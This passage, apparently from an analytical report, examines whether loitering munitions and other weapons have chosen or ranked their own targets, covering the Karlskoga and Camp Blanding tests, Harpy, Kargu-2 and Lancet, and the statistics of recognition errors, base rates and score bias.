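| Connection | Continuous, but not needed | None, according to the post's introduction |
| Person's role | Pilot on standby | No operator in the loop during the pursuit |
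| Length | Under 320 seconds | 5 km |
| End of the mission | Drone dropped an explosive | Drone pursued a target; the post describes no explosion |

The place is the same. "Arctic" can only describe the weather, since Karlskoga is about 800 km south of the Arctic Circle. Scaleout's home page also puts Winter Demo 2026, the ALMA demonstration and "contested Arctic environments" together, as if they were one event. The lengths are compatible too. If 5 km is the distance flown, the drone would have covered it in 250 seconds at the speed given in the post, about 20 metres a second.

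The main difficulty is that the post lists no engineering vehicle among the targets. An engineering vehicle may have stood in for a launcher or a radar vehicle, as often happens in trials, or the team may have flown several times with different targets. The most likely explanation is a single series of flights at Karlskoga in January, but the published evidence isn't enough to confirm this.

The only performance figures come from the February post, and they may not describe the flight that ended in an explosion. Single estimates of a target's position were off by 0.5% to 5%, and averaging many of them reduced the error to one or two metres. These figures measure how accurately the drone located an object, not whether it recognised the object correctly.

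### What the companies have not published

Neither company appears to have published the number of flights, how often the software misidentified an object, or how often it ranked the wrong object first. There is no public record of a test with decoys, or with civilian vehicles among the targets. Scaleout acknowledges that fog made it harder for its software to recognise objects but does not say by how much. *Sovereign Edge AI Software* (2026), a Scaleout sales brochure from May, calls a related ground system "field validated" but gives no error rates.

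One successful flight shows that the whole sequence can run on a small aircraft, but it is very little evidence of reliability. A drone that chose correctly only half the time would have an even chance of succeeding in a single flight. Even 29 flights without a mistake would show, with 95% confidence, only that the drone fails no more than about one time in ten. Companies also tend to publicise successful flights, and there were possible buyers for this system. Sweden announced in the same month that it would spend four billion kronor (about $437 million) on military drones, including long-range loitering munitions, according to AFP's *Sweden invests over $400 mn in military drones* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports no procurement order for the system.

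If there were no civilian objects on the range, that would matter more than the small number of flights, because the worst mistake the software could have made would be to attack the less valuable military vehicle.

Results from January may also not apply to later versions. Scaleout's chief executive, Andreas Hellander, acknowledges that models trained in one landscape do badly in another, so the recognition software is meant to keep changing. Scaleout uses federated learning, in which each unit trains the software on its own data and shares only the resulting changes. Hellander told reporters he hopes to issue several new versions within a single day or operation. Scaleout says a drone that loses its signal mid-mission keeps learning and merges its updates when it reconnects. The company also keeps a record of every version, so investigators could find out which one a drone was using when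 something went wrong. But an army that wanted error rates for each version before using it would have to test several a day.

### A different division of work in Florida

On 13 January 2026, the drone-software company Auterion and its partner Kraken Kinetics, which supplied the warheads, held a live-fire test at Camp Blanding, a military range in Florida. One operator directed three armed drones, which hit three separate targets at the same time. Auterion calls this the first such strike by a commercial provider. The details come from Auterion's press release, as reported in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*.

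In this test, the operator "assigned objectives and authorized effects", meaning that he or she gave the drones their tasks and approved the use of weapons. The software then handled navigation, kept the drones out of each other's way and guided them in the final approach. It did the work of three pilots, while the software at Karlskoga also chose among the objects it found. Nothing in the account suggests that the American drones ranked targets.

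How much the operator decided depends on what "objectives" means, which could be a particular vehicle for each drone or a general task that the software divided up. The report also omits the time between approval and impact, which matters because a vehicle's surroundings can change in a few minutes. As with the Swedish test, the company has published one successful result but no failure rate.

One person can look at three targets in turn and approve each, but Auterion has larger numbers in mind. Janes describes an earlier demonstration in Munich with ten drones, eight of them loitering munitions, and Inside Unmanned Systems cites Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, as saying the design can extend to "hundreds". An operator with hundreds of drones could not examine every target in the time available and would have to approve attacks in batches or by category. Software would then have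 to decide which drone attacked which object, and in what order.

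## Which weapons have chosen their own targets in war?

The flights at Karlskoga and Camp Blanding took place on test ranges, where the companies controlled the targets and could film everything. Evidence from combat is much poorer, because a video may show a drone diving into a tank but not whether a person or the software picked the tank. There were claims that some Kargu-2s, which are small Turkish loitering munitions, had attacked people in Libya without a human decision. Discussing these claims in June 2021, the drone researcher Zachary Kallenborn told the technology site The Verge that a Kargu-2 used autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". Rešlová reprints the article in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case for law students.

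A weapon's ability to choose its own targets therefore does not prove that it has done so in war. The weapons below range from those that only attack targets a person has chosen to a few that can rank several possible targets.

Evidence that a weapon has used such an ability in combat also varies in quality. An official finding is the strongest evidence, provided the officials investigated that particular point. A manufacturer's claim usually describes what a weapon can do, but customers may never have turned that capability on in war. A journalist's report depends on its sources, who are often manufacturers or soldiers on one side. Video is good evidence of what a weapon hit, but it gives little indication of whether the weapon or a person chose the target.

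| Weapon | How much of the choice it can make | Best public evidence that it chose in combat |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, a ship's defensive gun | Ranks approaching objects by danger | Official finding, from 1991 |
| Harpy, a radar-hunting munition | Finds a radar that matches its library | None confirmed |
| LOCAAS, an American munition | Designed to find vehicles of preset types | None; cancelled before entering service |
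| SPICE-250, an Israeli glide bomb | Recognises a preset target, according to its maker | None found in public accounts |
| Harop, a relative of the Harpy with cameras | Follows a target that an operator selects | None; video and official statements show use only |
| Kargu-2 | Disputed | UN panel's wording, which leaves the matter open |
| Lancet, a Russian munition | Follows an operator's target; its maker says it can also find one | None; videos show hits |
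| V2U, a Russian drone | Finds and selects targets, according to Ukraine | Claim by one of the warring parties |

### Weapons built to choose

American warships have carried the Phalanx gun since about 1980. Its radar tracks objects around the ship, and its computer discards those that are not approaching. Of the rest, in automatic mode, the gun fires at the one it rates most dangerous. It ranks only one broad kind of target, fast objects heading for the ship.

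On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship Missouri came under missile attack while the Phalanx gun on a nearby American frigate, the Jarrett, was in automatic mode. Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar. The US Defense Department later found that the gun had selected its own target, mistakenly fixing on the chaff, and had fired a burst that hit Missouri with four rounds.

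The Harpy is an attack weapon that selects targets automatically by comparing radar signals with a stored library. It can home in on a matching radar without immediate supervision, according to Watts and Bode (2023) in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)*. If the radar switches off, the Harpy breaks off the attack and goes back to circling.

The Harpy searches for one category of target, radars that are transmitting. If two matching radars transmit at once, some rule must settle which one it attacks, but its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries, has not publicly explained that rule. A later version, the Harpy NG, comes closer to ranking targets. Watts and Bode report that if it cannot find the target its operator designated, it can attack a secondary target or crash in a designated area, depending on how people have programmed it. This amounts to a priority list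 with two entries, but the weapon need not compare them because it moves to the second when it cannot find the first.

Radar signals make this kind of selection comparatively safe. Kallenborn said a child won't be carrying a high-powered radar, but image-recognition software might mistake the child for a soldier. The Mini Harpy, a smaller relative, likewise treats the two methods differently. It can reportedly carry out a whole attack on a transmitting radar by itself, but a person guides it when it uses its camera against a target that isn't transmitting.

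Israel, China, India, South Korea and Turkey have all acquired Harpys, according to Watts and Bode. The Harpy is the standard example of an autonomous weapon, but it remains uncertain whether any of these countries has used it autonomously in combat, Bode and Watts write in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023), a longer report published with the catalogue.

The United States tried to extend the method from radars to vehicles with the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS. This small jet-powered munition used a laser scanner to measure the shapes of objects on the ground, and its software compared them with stored models of military vehicles. A tank keeps its shape even when its crew switch everything off, so this approach would have considerably widened the range of possible targets. Engineers were working on this kind of target selection long before the present interest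 in AI, but the programme ended in the 2000s before the weapon entered service, so there is no evidence of how it performed in combat.

The SPICE-250 is a glide bomb, so it doesn't loiter. An aircraft releases it towards an area people have already chosen. Its Israeli manufacturer, Rafael, announced in 2019 that its software could recognise a preset target during the approach, with or without an operator's help. The software may have to choose between several launchers if people have specified a type, whereas it only has to find the launcher again if they have specified a particular one. Air forces have used other SPICE bombs in combat, but no public account appears to show this software choosing between objects in war.

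### Harops over Nagorno-Karabakh

Azerbaijan and Armenia fought over Nagorno-Karabakh for a few days in April 2016 and on a larger scale in 2020. Bode and Watts write that the 2016 fighting may have included the first combat use of a loitering munition. Footage appeared to show an Azerbaijani Harop over the region, and a spokesman for Armenia's defence ministry said that one had struck a bus and killed seven military volunteers. Time magazine later suggested that the seven might have been the first people killed by a "killer robot".

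Video and a statement by the side that was attacked are the evidence that a Harop hit the bus, but there is no comparable evidence that the weapon chose the bus. The Harop flies itself to the search area, and an operator then selects the target by hand. On that description, a person chose the target. Bode and Watts are more cautious and write that nobody can judge the quality of human control without knowing the details of the strike.

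In 2020, Azerbaijan had an estimated 50 Harops and 180 loitering munitions of two other types. Independent analysts used photographs and videos to count destroyed Armenian tanks, artillery, radars and trucks, but the images generally don't show which munition destroyed each one.

Bode and Watts report that Azerbaijan seems to have used loitering munitions mainly against radars and missile launchers at first, and later against artillery, troops, armour and supply lines. Any competent air staff would choose this order, since destroying the air defences first makes every later attack easier. So although the order resembles a priority list, it is no evidence that software ranked the targets.

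### What the UN panel wrote about Libya

The best-known claim that a weapon attacked people by itself rests on two sentences in a 548-page report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which was monitoring an arms embargo during the country's civil war. In 2020, the Turkish-backed forces of the Government of National Accord drove General Khalifa Haftar's troops back from Tripoli. The panel wrote that drones "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops.

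The panel attributed these attacks to larger armed drones "or" to lethal autonomous weapons systems, such as the Kargu-2, and other loitering munitions. It said the autonomous systems were programmed "to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the ...", which it called a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

The "or" in the panel's wording leaves open which kind of aircraft attacked which convoy or group of soldiers. The larger drones, which people fly by remote control, could have carried out any particular attack. The passage gives no date, place or number of victims for an attack by a Kargu-2.

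The sentence about connectivity describes how the weapons were programmed. It doesn't establish that a Kargu-2 attacked while disconnected. Bode and Watts point out that the panel never states whether it believed the weapon was operating autonomously or manually.

A person can still choose the target of a weapon that attacks without a connection to its operator. A 2018 promotional video by STM, the Kargu-2's maker, advertised the ability to "autonomously fire-and-forget through entry of the target coordinates". In that mode, a person picks the place and the drone needs no link to reach it. The panel's word "find" suggests that the weapon also searched for something, but the panel doesn't explain in that passage what it was looking for or who had decided that.

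The evidence that autonomous weapons killed anyone is also weaker than it looks. News accounts connected the panel's phrase "significant casualties" with Haftar's retreating soldiers. But the phrase follows a sentence about the Pantsir, an air-defence system that Haftar's side was using, and "these", the panel's word for what suffered the casualties, most naturally refers to the Pantsirs. People operate Pantsirs, so some of them probably died. However, the panel attributes the losses to armed drones and autonomous weapons together, and it mentions howitzers and rocket launchers in the same offensive. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis, notes that the panel does not say for certain that autonomous weapons killed anyone.

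The panel's firm finding was about the embargo. It listed the Kargu-2, identified on 27 May 2020, among the weapons that Turkey had transferred to Libya. To establish a violation, the panel had to show that the weapon was in Libya and who had sent it, but not who or what selected its targets. The same table lists a Harpy, identified on 6 April, which attracted little of the publicity even though its ability to select its own target is far better documented.

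Much of the press coverage made stronger claims than the panel did. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) opens by stating that a drone able to select and engage targets on its own had attacked soldiers in Libya. It then adds "if confirmed" and acknowledges that nobody knew whether any soldiers had died.

Kallenborn thought the passage "heavily implies" that the weapons used machine learning to attack. Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, agreed that the Kargu-2 could operate autonomously but thought nobody knew whether it had. He also noted that the fighting involved long-range missiles and howitzers, which makes it harder to attribute casualties to one weapon.

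STM denied the claim, as Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reported. Its chief executive at the time, Hakan Güleryüz, said the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pushed a button. He also said its software could tell humans, animals and vehicles apart, which is most of what a weapon needs to find a category of target.

The denial seems inconsistent with the company's earlier advertising. Before the panel's report, STM advertised autonomous and manual modes, and algorithms that could respond to targets such as a "vehicle, person etc." Afterwards, it described precision strikes as fully under the operator's control and dropped the word "autonomous" from its description of the weapon. Bode and Watts think STM probably changed its language rather than the technology. This seems likelier, since the new wording appeared soon after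 the bad publicity.

Neither the panel's wording nor STM's denial proves whether a Kargu-2 attacked people without a human choosing them. If such an attack did happen, the passage would support only the claim that the weapon found a member of a category. Nothing in it suggests that a Kargu-2 compared a truck with a missile launcher and ranked one higher.

### What the 2023 catalogue recorded

Libya's war was one of three that Bode and Watts examined. They also used public information to catalogue 24 loitering munitions from ten countries. Eight of the munitions were Israeli and four were American. At least 16 states had acquired these weapons.

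The 24 weapons were chosen to include some from established makers, some from newer producers such as Turkey and Poland, and some that armies had used in combat. A few never entered service, such as Britain's cancelled Fire Shadow. The selection excludes drones used by non-state groups and the Iranian Shahed-136, which flies to preset coordinates and does not loiter. Because the 24 are not a random sample, the share of them with a given feature is not an estimate for loitering munitions in general.

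Bode and Watts chose to write a descriptive entry for each weapon under standard headings, whereas researchers for some earlier databases marked each feature as present or absent so that they could count it. Three of the headings concern autonomy: autonomous attack, human control over targeting, and autonomous flight. No heading covers whether the weapon ranks its targets, so a weapon that does and one that attacks the first match could have very similar entries.

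All 24 weapons appeared to have some automatic navigation. Makers or commentators described at least eight as having software that recognises targets or objects. Fourteen could carry fragmentation warheads meant for use against people. Bode and Watts treat this as a sign that target categories have widened since the first weapons built to attack radars.

Most makers advertised their weapons as having a human in the loop, and most of the weapons reportedly allowed the operator to call off an attack. Yet Bode and Watts conclude that the weapons seem to have a "latent capability" to identify, select and strike targets without further human intervention. If they are right, operating procedures or software settings keep the person in the loop. An army could change either without buying a new weapon, and an outsider would be unlikely to notice.

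The two researchers say they never watched any of the weapons being tested or used. They relied on brochures, government statements, news reports and social media, and they regard the entries as indicative. Manufacturers have a motive to exaggerate autonomy to buyers and play it down before the United Nations, so the same feature may sound different in two documents. Even an accurate description of a weapon does not show what orders soldiers have for using it.

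Some of the information is uncertain, as the Lancet shows. Bode and Watts found references to AI for only two of the 24 weapons, the Kargu-2 and the Lancet-3, but they don't include the Lancet-3 among the eight with recognition software. Both findings can be correct, because a maker may advertise "AI" without explaining what it does, but they don't show how a Lancet finds its target.

### Lancets and the limits of video

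Russia has used the Lancet in large numbers in Ukraine since October 2022, mainly against valuable equipment such as artillery and air defences. Many of the attacks are on video. Oryx, a group that tracks military losses from published images, used such footage to list the vehicles and guns that Lancets struck and to assess the accuracy of the strikes.

The Lancet's maker, Zala Aero, says it can locate and strike "a given target" autonomously, which could mean that it finds an object somebody has already chosen. The journalist David Hambling reported in Forbes that it could fly to a waiting area and use its camera to locate a target without human guidance. But the Lancet sends video to its operator, who can inspect a target before the attack, and it can reportedly receive target information from a reconnaissance drone.

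This last arrangement could explain the high proportion of valuable targets. A reconnaissance drone finds a howitzer, officers decide it's worth a Lancet, and the Lancet attacks it. The video would look the same if the Lancet had ranked the howitzer above three trucks on its own. Russia also decides which videos to publish, and it has little reason to release those of Lancets attacking worthless targets.

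Many English-language articles said that the KUB, another Zala weapon, used AI to recognise targets in real time. Bode and Watts traced the claim to a Zala fact sheet that describes a recognition system the company was developing but doesn't mention the KUB. Zala says the weapon flies either to coordinates that people enter or towards an object that matches an image. People choose the place when they enter coordinates, but with an image the weapon may be searching for a category of object, and it is unclear whether an operator checks the match before the attack.

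Descriptions of the American Switchblade, which Ukraine has used, are clearer about what the operator and the weapon each do. The operator designates a target, and the weapon tracks it even if it moves. But an official at its maker, AeroVironment, said the technology for a fully autonomous mission with the Switchblade "pretty much exists today".

### When jamming cuts the link

The military argument for removing the person has been tested hardest in Ukraine, where both sides jam radio links and satellite navigation on a large scale. Fortune (2025) reports that many American drones have failed to perform there. The V-BAT, a surveillance drone made by the American company Shield AI, passed demanding Ukrainian jamming tests after eight months of modifications in 2024. According to the company, V-BATs flew more than 35 missions in 2025 and identified more than 200 Russian targets.

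If both figures are close to their minimums, the drone found about six targets per mission. That shows it can keep finding targets under jamming, if the company counted correctly. But the V-BAT is a surveillance drone, so what happens to those targets is a separate decision. Six targets found in one flight need to be ranked, and nothing in the account suggests that the drone ranked them.

When a loitering munition loses contact with its operator, it may miss or crash. Photographs from Kyiv in March 2022 show several KUBs lying unexploded, and Bode and Watts infer that they either malfunctioned or were disabled by Ukrainian electronic warfare. With last mile targeting, the software may finish the attack on a target the pilot has already marked. Makers on both sides offer this feature. The pilot still chooses the target, but can no longer call off the attack if an ambulance pulls up beside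 it. The software might also continue the search and choose a target itself.

The strongest public claim that a weapon in this war chooses its own targets comes from Ukraine's military intelligence service. In June 2025, it said a Russian drone, the V2U, could use AI to search for and select targets autonomously. The service had captured examples to examine, so its account is better than a guess from video. But examining a captured drone can reveal what it was built to do more readily than what it did on a particular day, and Ukraine has an interest in drawing attention to Russian weapons. Even if the claim is accurate, "select" may mean only that the drone attacks the first vehicle it recognises.

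An army can also keep the choice of target with a human pilot despite jamming. Both sides have used drones that unwind a thin optical fibre as they fly, which carries the video and the pilot's commands without a radio signal. The fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break, but these drones are widely used, which shows that armies under heavy jamming still find it worthwhile to keep a pilot connected.

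### Shield AI's 75%

In Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions*, Shield AI's president, Ryan Tseng, says that munitions using the company's Hivemind software hit their targets at least 75% of the time "in real conflicts", including the war in Ukraine. He says jamming had reduced the rate for GPS-guided munitions to below 5%.

An improvement of that size is plausible, because a munition that depends on satellite signals may miss by a long way when it loses them, while one that can navigate by other means may still arrive. But the figures come from the company's own data, which Tseng gave in an interview at an arms fair, and the published account doesn't include the number of launches, a list of targets or an independent check. The two percentages may also measure different things. The lower one is a probability of kill, normally the chance that a weapon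 destroys its target, while the higher one is a rate of strikes, and a weapon can strike a target without destroying it.

It is also unclear what the software contributed. According to Shield AI's *Powered by Hivemind*, the company has installed Hivemind on more than 30 types of aircraft, from small drones to large uncrewed combat aircraft, and the software is meant to cope with jamming, broken links and changing targets while coordinating with other drones. If most of the munitions behind the 75% figure were flying to buildings whose positions people had supplied, the figure is evidence that the software navigates well, but not that it can choose targets.

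Above all, a hit rate does not measure whether the weapon chose correctly. Suppose 100 munitions attack objects their software selected, and 75 hit. If ten of the 75 objects were farm tractors, the hit rate would still be 75%. It would also be 75% if every munition had attacked a truck beside a missile launcher. To judge the choice, someone would have to record what else was in view, which object the commander would have preferred, and whether the software had identified the object correctly. Neither Shield AI nor any other company appears to have published such a record from combat.

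### Has any weapon ranked different kinds of target in combat?

No public source found so far documents a loitering munition ranking targets by threat in war. The Phalanx has ranked targets in war, but it compares approaching objects by the danger they pose to one ship. The Harpy NG can store a first and a second choice of target, but there is no confirmed account of it using this ranking in combat. The claims about the Kargu-2 and the V2U, if true, would show that a weapon found a target, but not that it ranked one kind of target above another. The Swedish flight is better documented in this respect than any attack in war.

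Weapons may still have chosen their own targets in war. Armies rarely publish how their weapons select targets, and the choice leaves no trace that a bystander could film. Some of these weapons already have recognition software, so adding a short priority list would be a small technical step. Proof would probably have to come from the weapon's own records, which are usually destroyed with it unless it has already sent them back.

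## How often would the ranking be wrong, and why?

Nobody outside the armies and manufacturers has the records needed to calculate an error rate from combat. But simple arithmetic shows how errors build up, and researchers have published tests of the recognition software that any ranking depends on.

### Four kinds of error

The ranking of the vehicles at the edge of the village could be wrong in four ways. The software may miss an object, perhaps because branches hide half of the launcher beside the wood. It may misclassify an object, for example by mistaking the tractor for a launcher. It may classify everything correctly and still rank the wrong vehicle first, because its weights don't reflect what the commander wants or because it wrongly estimated where the tank was heading. Finally, the situation may change after the ranking, for example if the tank's crew surrenders or the ambulance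 stops beside the tank.

The harm depends on which object the software gets wrong. If it misses the launcher, the army loses an opportunity, and if it chooses the less important of two enemy tanks, the failure is mainly military. But a civilian may die if the weapon attacks a tractor, or if the software misses a farmer standing behind the tank and the attack doesn't take him into account.

Wrong rankings are the hardest errors to count. People can find out afterwards whether a vehicle was a tractor, but officers may disagree about whether a launcher should rank above a bridge-layer. The experts Taşdemir and Atan surveyed disagreed in this way about air targets.

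A hit rate does not fully measure any of the four. It counts a hit on the wrong object as a success and leaves out objects that the weapon never detected. It reflects some changes after the ranking, because a vehicle that drives off may escape, but it does not reflect the arrival of an ambulance.

Small error rates also combine. Suppose the software's detection, classification and ranking are each correct 90% of the time, and the situation stays the same 90% of the time. If these failures are independent, the whole sequence goes right only about 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

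### When most of the traffic is civilian

Suppose 5 military and 95 civilian vehicles pass along a road while a munition circles above it. The recognition software flags 90% of the military vehicles as targets and wrongly flags 5% of the civilian ones. On average it flags 4.5 military vehicles and 4.75 civilian ones, so about half of the flagged vehicles are civilian.

The software still classifies almost 95 of the 100 vehicles correctly, and its maker could truthfully advertise it as 95% accurate. The trouble comes from the base rate, the share of vehicles that are military to begin with. With the same software on different roads, the results change greatly:

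| Military vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Military flagged | Civilian flagged | Civilian share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 45 | 2.5 | 5% |
| 5 | 95 | 4.5 | 4.75 | 51% |
| 1 | 99 | 0.9 | 4.95 | 85% |

The designers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.5%, without missing any more military vehicles, to bring the civilian share on the middle road down to 10%. Tests on a range with five military vehicles and no civilian ones would not reveal the problem.

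These numbers are invented, but real base rates can be very low. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, cut aerial photographs of Utah into squares covering about 14 metres of ground on each side. Only 1,510 of the 270,557 squares in their test set, or about 0.6%, contained a car or other small vehicle. For half of its alarms to be right, software that found 90% of those squares would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% per empty square. Detectors may well achieve that, because bare ground is much harder to mistake for a vehicle than a tractor is for a launcher. But when a weapon searches a large area, even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms.

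### A rule for attacking nothing

A ranking always puts something first, so the weapon needs a separate rule for when to attack nothing. The simplest rule is a threshold, a minimum score an object must reach before the weapon may attack it.

Flagging is already a threshold of this kind, and it doesn't work well on the road. If all five military vehicles leave, the software still flags an average of 4.75 of the 95 civilian vehicles. If the errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one is over 99%, so the weapon would almost certainly have a "best target" on a road with no lawful targets.

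Designers can raise the threshold, but then the software misses more real targets, and they can't be sure how many. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports on a road-scene detector that researchers tested on images unlike its training data. At the threshold they had chosen beforehand, most of its errors were misses, and setting a threshold on familiar images did not guarantee a particular miss rate on unfamiliar ones.

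A threshold also applies only to objects the software has detected. According to *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025), object detectors give no probability that an area is unoccupied. If a detector detects only a tank, it has not estimated the chance that the ground around the tank is clear. A rule such as "attack only if no civilians are detected" would therefore depend on a probability the software doesn't supply.

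The munition has limited flight time and seldom comes back, so holding fire usually means losing it without hitting a target. That might tempt designers to lower the threshold as the battery runs down, which would let through the doubtful objects the threshold was meant to exclude.

### Why the top score is probably too high

Every score is an estimate, and the highest of several uncertain scores is more likely than the others to be an overestimate. An object may rank first partly because random error raised its score. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect its actual value to be lower than the estimate, even if the estimates are neither too high nor too low on average.

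In an example from Smith and Winkler, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate of their value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With ten options the highest would average about 1.5, and with a hundred about 2.5. A munition that circles for two hours and compares a hundred similar vehicles would therefore tend to overrate its top-ranked target more than one that compares three.

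The overestimate shrinks as the true values move further apart, because a target that is clearly the greatest threat, such as a tank among bicycles, doesn't need an error in its favour to rank first. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed this pattern when they corrected some of the paper's figures.

If all the scores are equally uncertain, the object with the highest score is still the best guess, even if that score is inflated. It is a mistake, though, to take the score at face value, for example when comparing it with the threshold. Scores vary more for objects that are harder to see, so a half-hidden tractor is more likely to come first by chance than one in plain view.

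A threshold can make the overestimate worse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) is about language models, but its statistics apply to any noisy selection. If an object's true score is one standard deviation below the threshold, random error lifts it over the threshold about 16% of the time. When that happens, its score is about 1.5 standard deviations too high on average. The bias grows when few candidates are real targets, as on a road full of civilian traffic.

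A second look can correct the score if its errors are independent of those in the first. Successive frames from one camera, in the same fog and from a similar angle, share many of their errors, so a hundred frames may add little to the first. Statisticians can also correct the top-ranked target's score without a second look. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) offers a method that adjusts to the amount of selection bias. But any such correction needs a reliable measure of how uncertain each score is, and recognition software often lacks one.

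### Recognition in unfamiliar conditions

The error rates in the road example are fixed, but real ones change with the surroundings. According to a collection of papers from the Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at the US Military Academy, machine-learning software identifies patterns reliably only in conditions like those it was trained on. Even a different background colour could reduce its accuracy.

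Many researchers measure this with average precision. It combines the share of real objects a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct, across a range of thresholds. A perfect score is 100, but a score of 60 does not mean the detector recognises 60% of vehicles.

Fang and colleagues tested the effect of terrain by training four detectors on aerial photographs from New Zealand or from a public collection, then trying them on photographs of Utah. The scores ranged from 50 to 71. One detector scored 63 after training on the New Zealand photographs and 71 after training on the public collection. General-purpose detectors, which look for whatever object a user names, scored only 9 to 18. Further training on artificial images of Utah raised the four detectors' scores to between 67 and 76. But making those images required real photographs of Utah, labelled to show whether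 each contained a vehicle, and an army may not have such photographs of the next battlefield.

Military footage can be much harder. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors on 3,316 frames of people and of military and civilian vehicles. Some scenes had snow or rain, and trees hid some of the objects. None of the detectors could have been trained on the footage, because it had never been public. The best score on aerial footage was 27. For small objects seen from the air, no detector reached 10 on a stricter version of the measure.

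Those results probably understate what a purpose-built weapon could do, since none of the detectors had been trained for the task on military images. Some of the low scores also came from harmless discrepancies, such as a detector outlining a tank without its gun barrel. All the aerial footage came from one site in France. In one respect, though, the test was easier than a weapon's task. Liezenga and colleagues put tanks, cars and vans into a single "vehicle" class, so even a detector with a perfect score would not have distinguished a tank from a delivery van. They acknowledge that a human operator would have to judge the threat.

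Training on military images helps, but van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) found in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* that it can help much less in bad conditions. They covered more and more of each picture of 18 types of military vehicle with simulated rain, snow or larger obstructions. After they trained the final stage of one model on military vehicles, its accuracy on clear pictures rose from 55.6% to 88.0%. But the share of its clear-picture accuracy that it kept in snow, averaged over all levels from none to total, fell from 54% to 36%. Multiplying the two figures gives an average accuracy in snow of about 30% before training and 32% after, a gain of about two percentage points compared with 32 on clear pictures.

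Larger models did better in the same tests. The largest of the six reached 88.5% accuracy on clear pictures without special training. Across the different obstructions, it kept an average of 77% of that accuracy, while the smallest kept 56% of its own. The largest was about 20 times the size of the smallest, which matters for a munition that has to carry its own computer.

Camouflage also caused a large drop. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on uncamouflaged military vehicles. Its average precision was 86.6 on similar pictures but 56.8 on camouflaged vehicles. Adding artificially camouflaged pictures to the training set raised the score on real camouflage to 69.9, recovering less than half of the loss.

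The test set was small, with 303 pictures of camouflaged vehicles, and most were close-ups taken from the ground. The vehicles were generally still visible, so the main difficulty was telling similar types apart. Confusing two types is enough to change the order of a ranking by type. In pictures taken from the air, the software might miss the vehicles altogether.

Decoys cause the opposite error, in which the software detects a target that isn't there. An enemy has most reason to imitate its most valuable equipment, so a ranking by value would tend to put a convincing decoy near the top. None of these studies tested decoys, but the problem dates back to at least 1991, when a Phalanx gun fired at chaff.

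Heat-sensing cameras help at night but don't remove the need for varied tests. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) notes that collections of infrared drone images differ in time of day, altitude and weather, which makes it hard for software trained on one to work on another. Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) imitated such conditions in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* by making thermal, night-vision and obscured versions of a set of drone images. But an ordinary photograph recoloured to look thermal contains no measurement of heat, so it can't show whether the bridge-layer's engine is cold.

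*Sensing the Threat* (2026), from the American think tank SCSP, argues that computer vision is mature and that intelligence and defence organisations have been slow to adopt it. This argument concerns detecting changes from a known baseline and following objects over time. Analysts can do both with repeated images of the same places, but a munition arriving over an unfamiliar village has no baseline. The software may therefore be good enough to direct an analyst's attention but not to choose a target.

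### Does the software know when it is unsure?

Errors would matter less if the software gave low confidence scores when it was likely to be wrong, because a threshold could then exclude the doubtful cases. A calibrated detector's scores match its accuracy, so detections scored 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time. According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detection in unfamiliar conditions, calibration often breaks down when conditions change. A detector may become overconfident or underconfident, and the miscalibration may differ by object type, size or region.

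Even in familiar conditions, raw scores can mislead. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) examined software that sorted images of vehicles from images of animals, and found that its scores were too close to 0 and 1, so they overstated certainty in both directions. Detectors that search for an object described in words can also score the same object differently when the wording changes. In tests on plants, *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026) found that an object could score 0.78 with one wording and 0.15 with another, so a threshold of 0.5 would accept it only with the first wording.

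Engineers can adjust the scores afterwards, but they normally need correctly labelled images from the new conditions, which an army may get only after the fighting has started. The adjustment also doesn't improve recognition. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* cites a test in which recalibration made the scores in fog a better guide to how often the detector was right, but the detector still located objects less accurately.

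Calibration also depends on the mix of traffic. In the road example, a flagged vehicle is military about 95% of the time if half the vehicles are military, but only 49% of the time if 5% are. If a designer tested on the evenly mixed road and labelled every flag "95% confident", the label would be badly wrong on the road with 5% military traffic, even with the same weather, camera and software.

If a formula adds confidence to a target's value, as Scaleout's may do, confidence that is too high for one type of vehicle moves that type up the list even though it is no more important.

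### People misidentify targets too

In tests of Maven, American software that identifies objects in drone and satellite imagery, human analysts were more accurate than the software. Analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified objects correctly about 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. The comparison is rough, but it is relevant because supporters of autonomous weapons can argue that the software only has to make fewer mistakes than people do.

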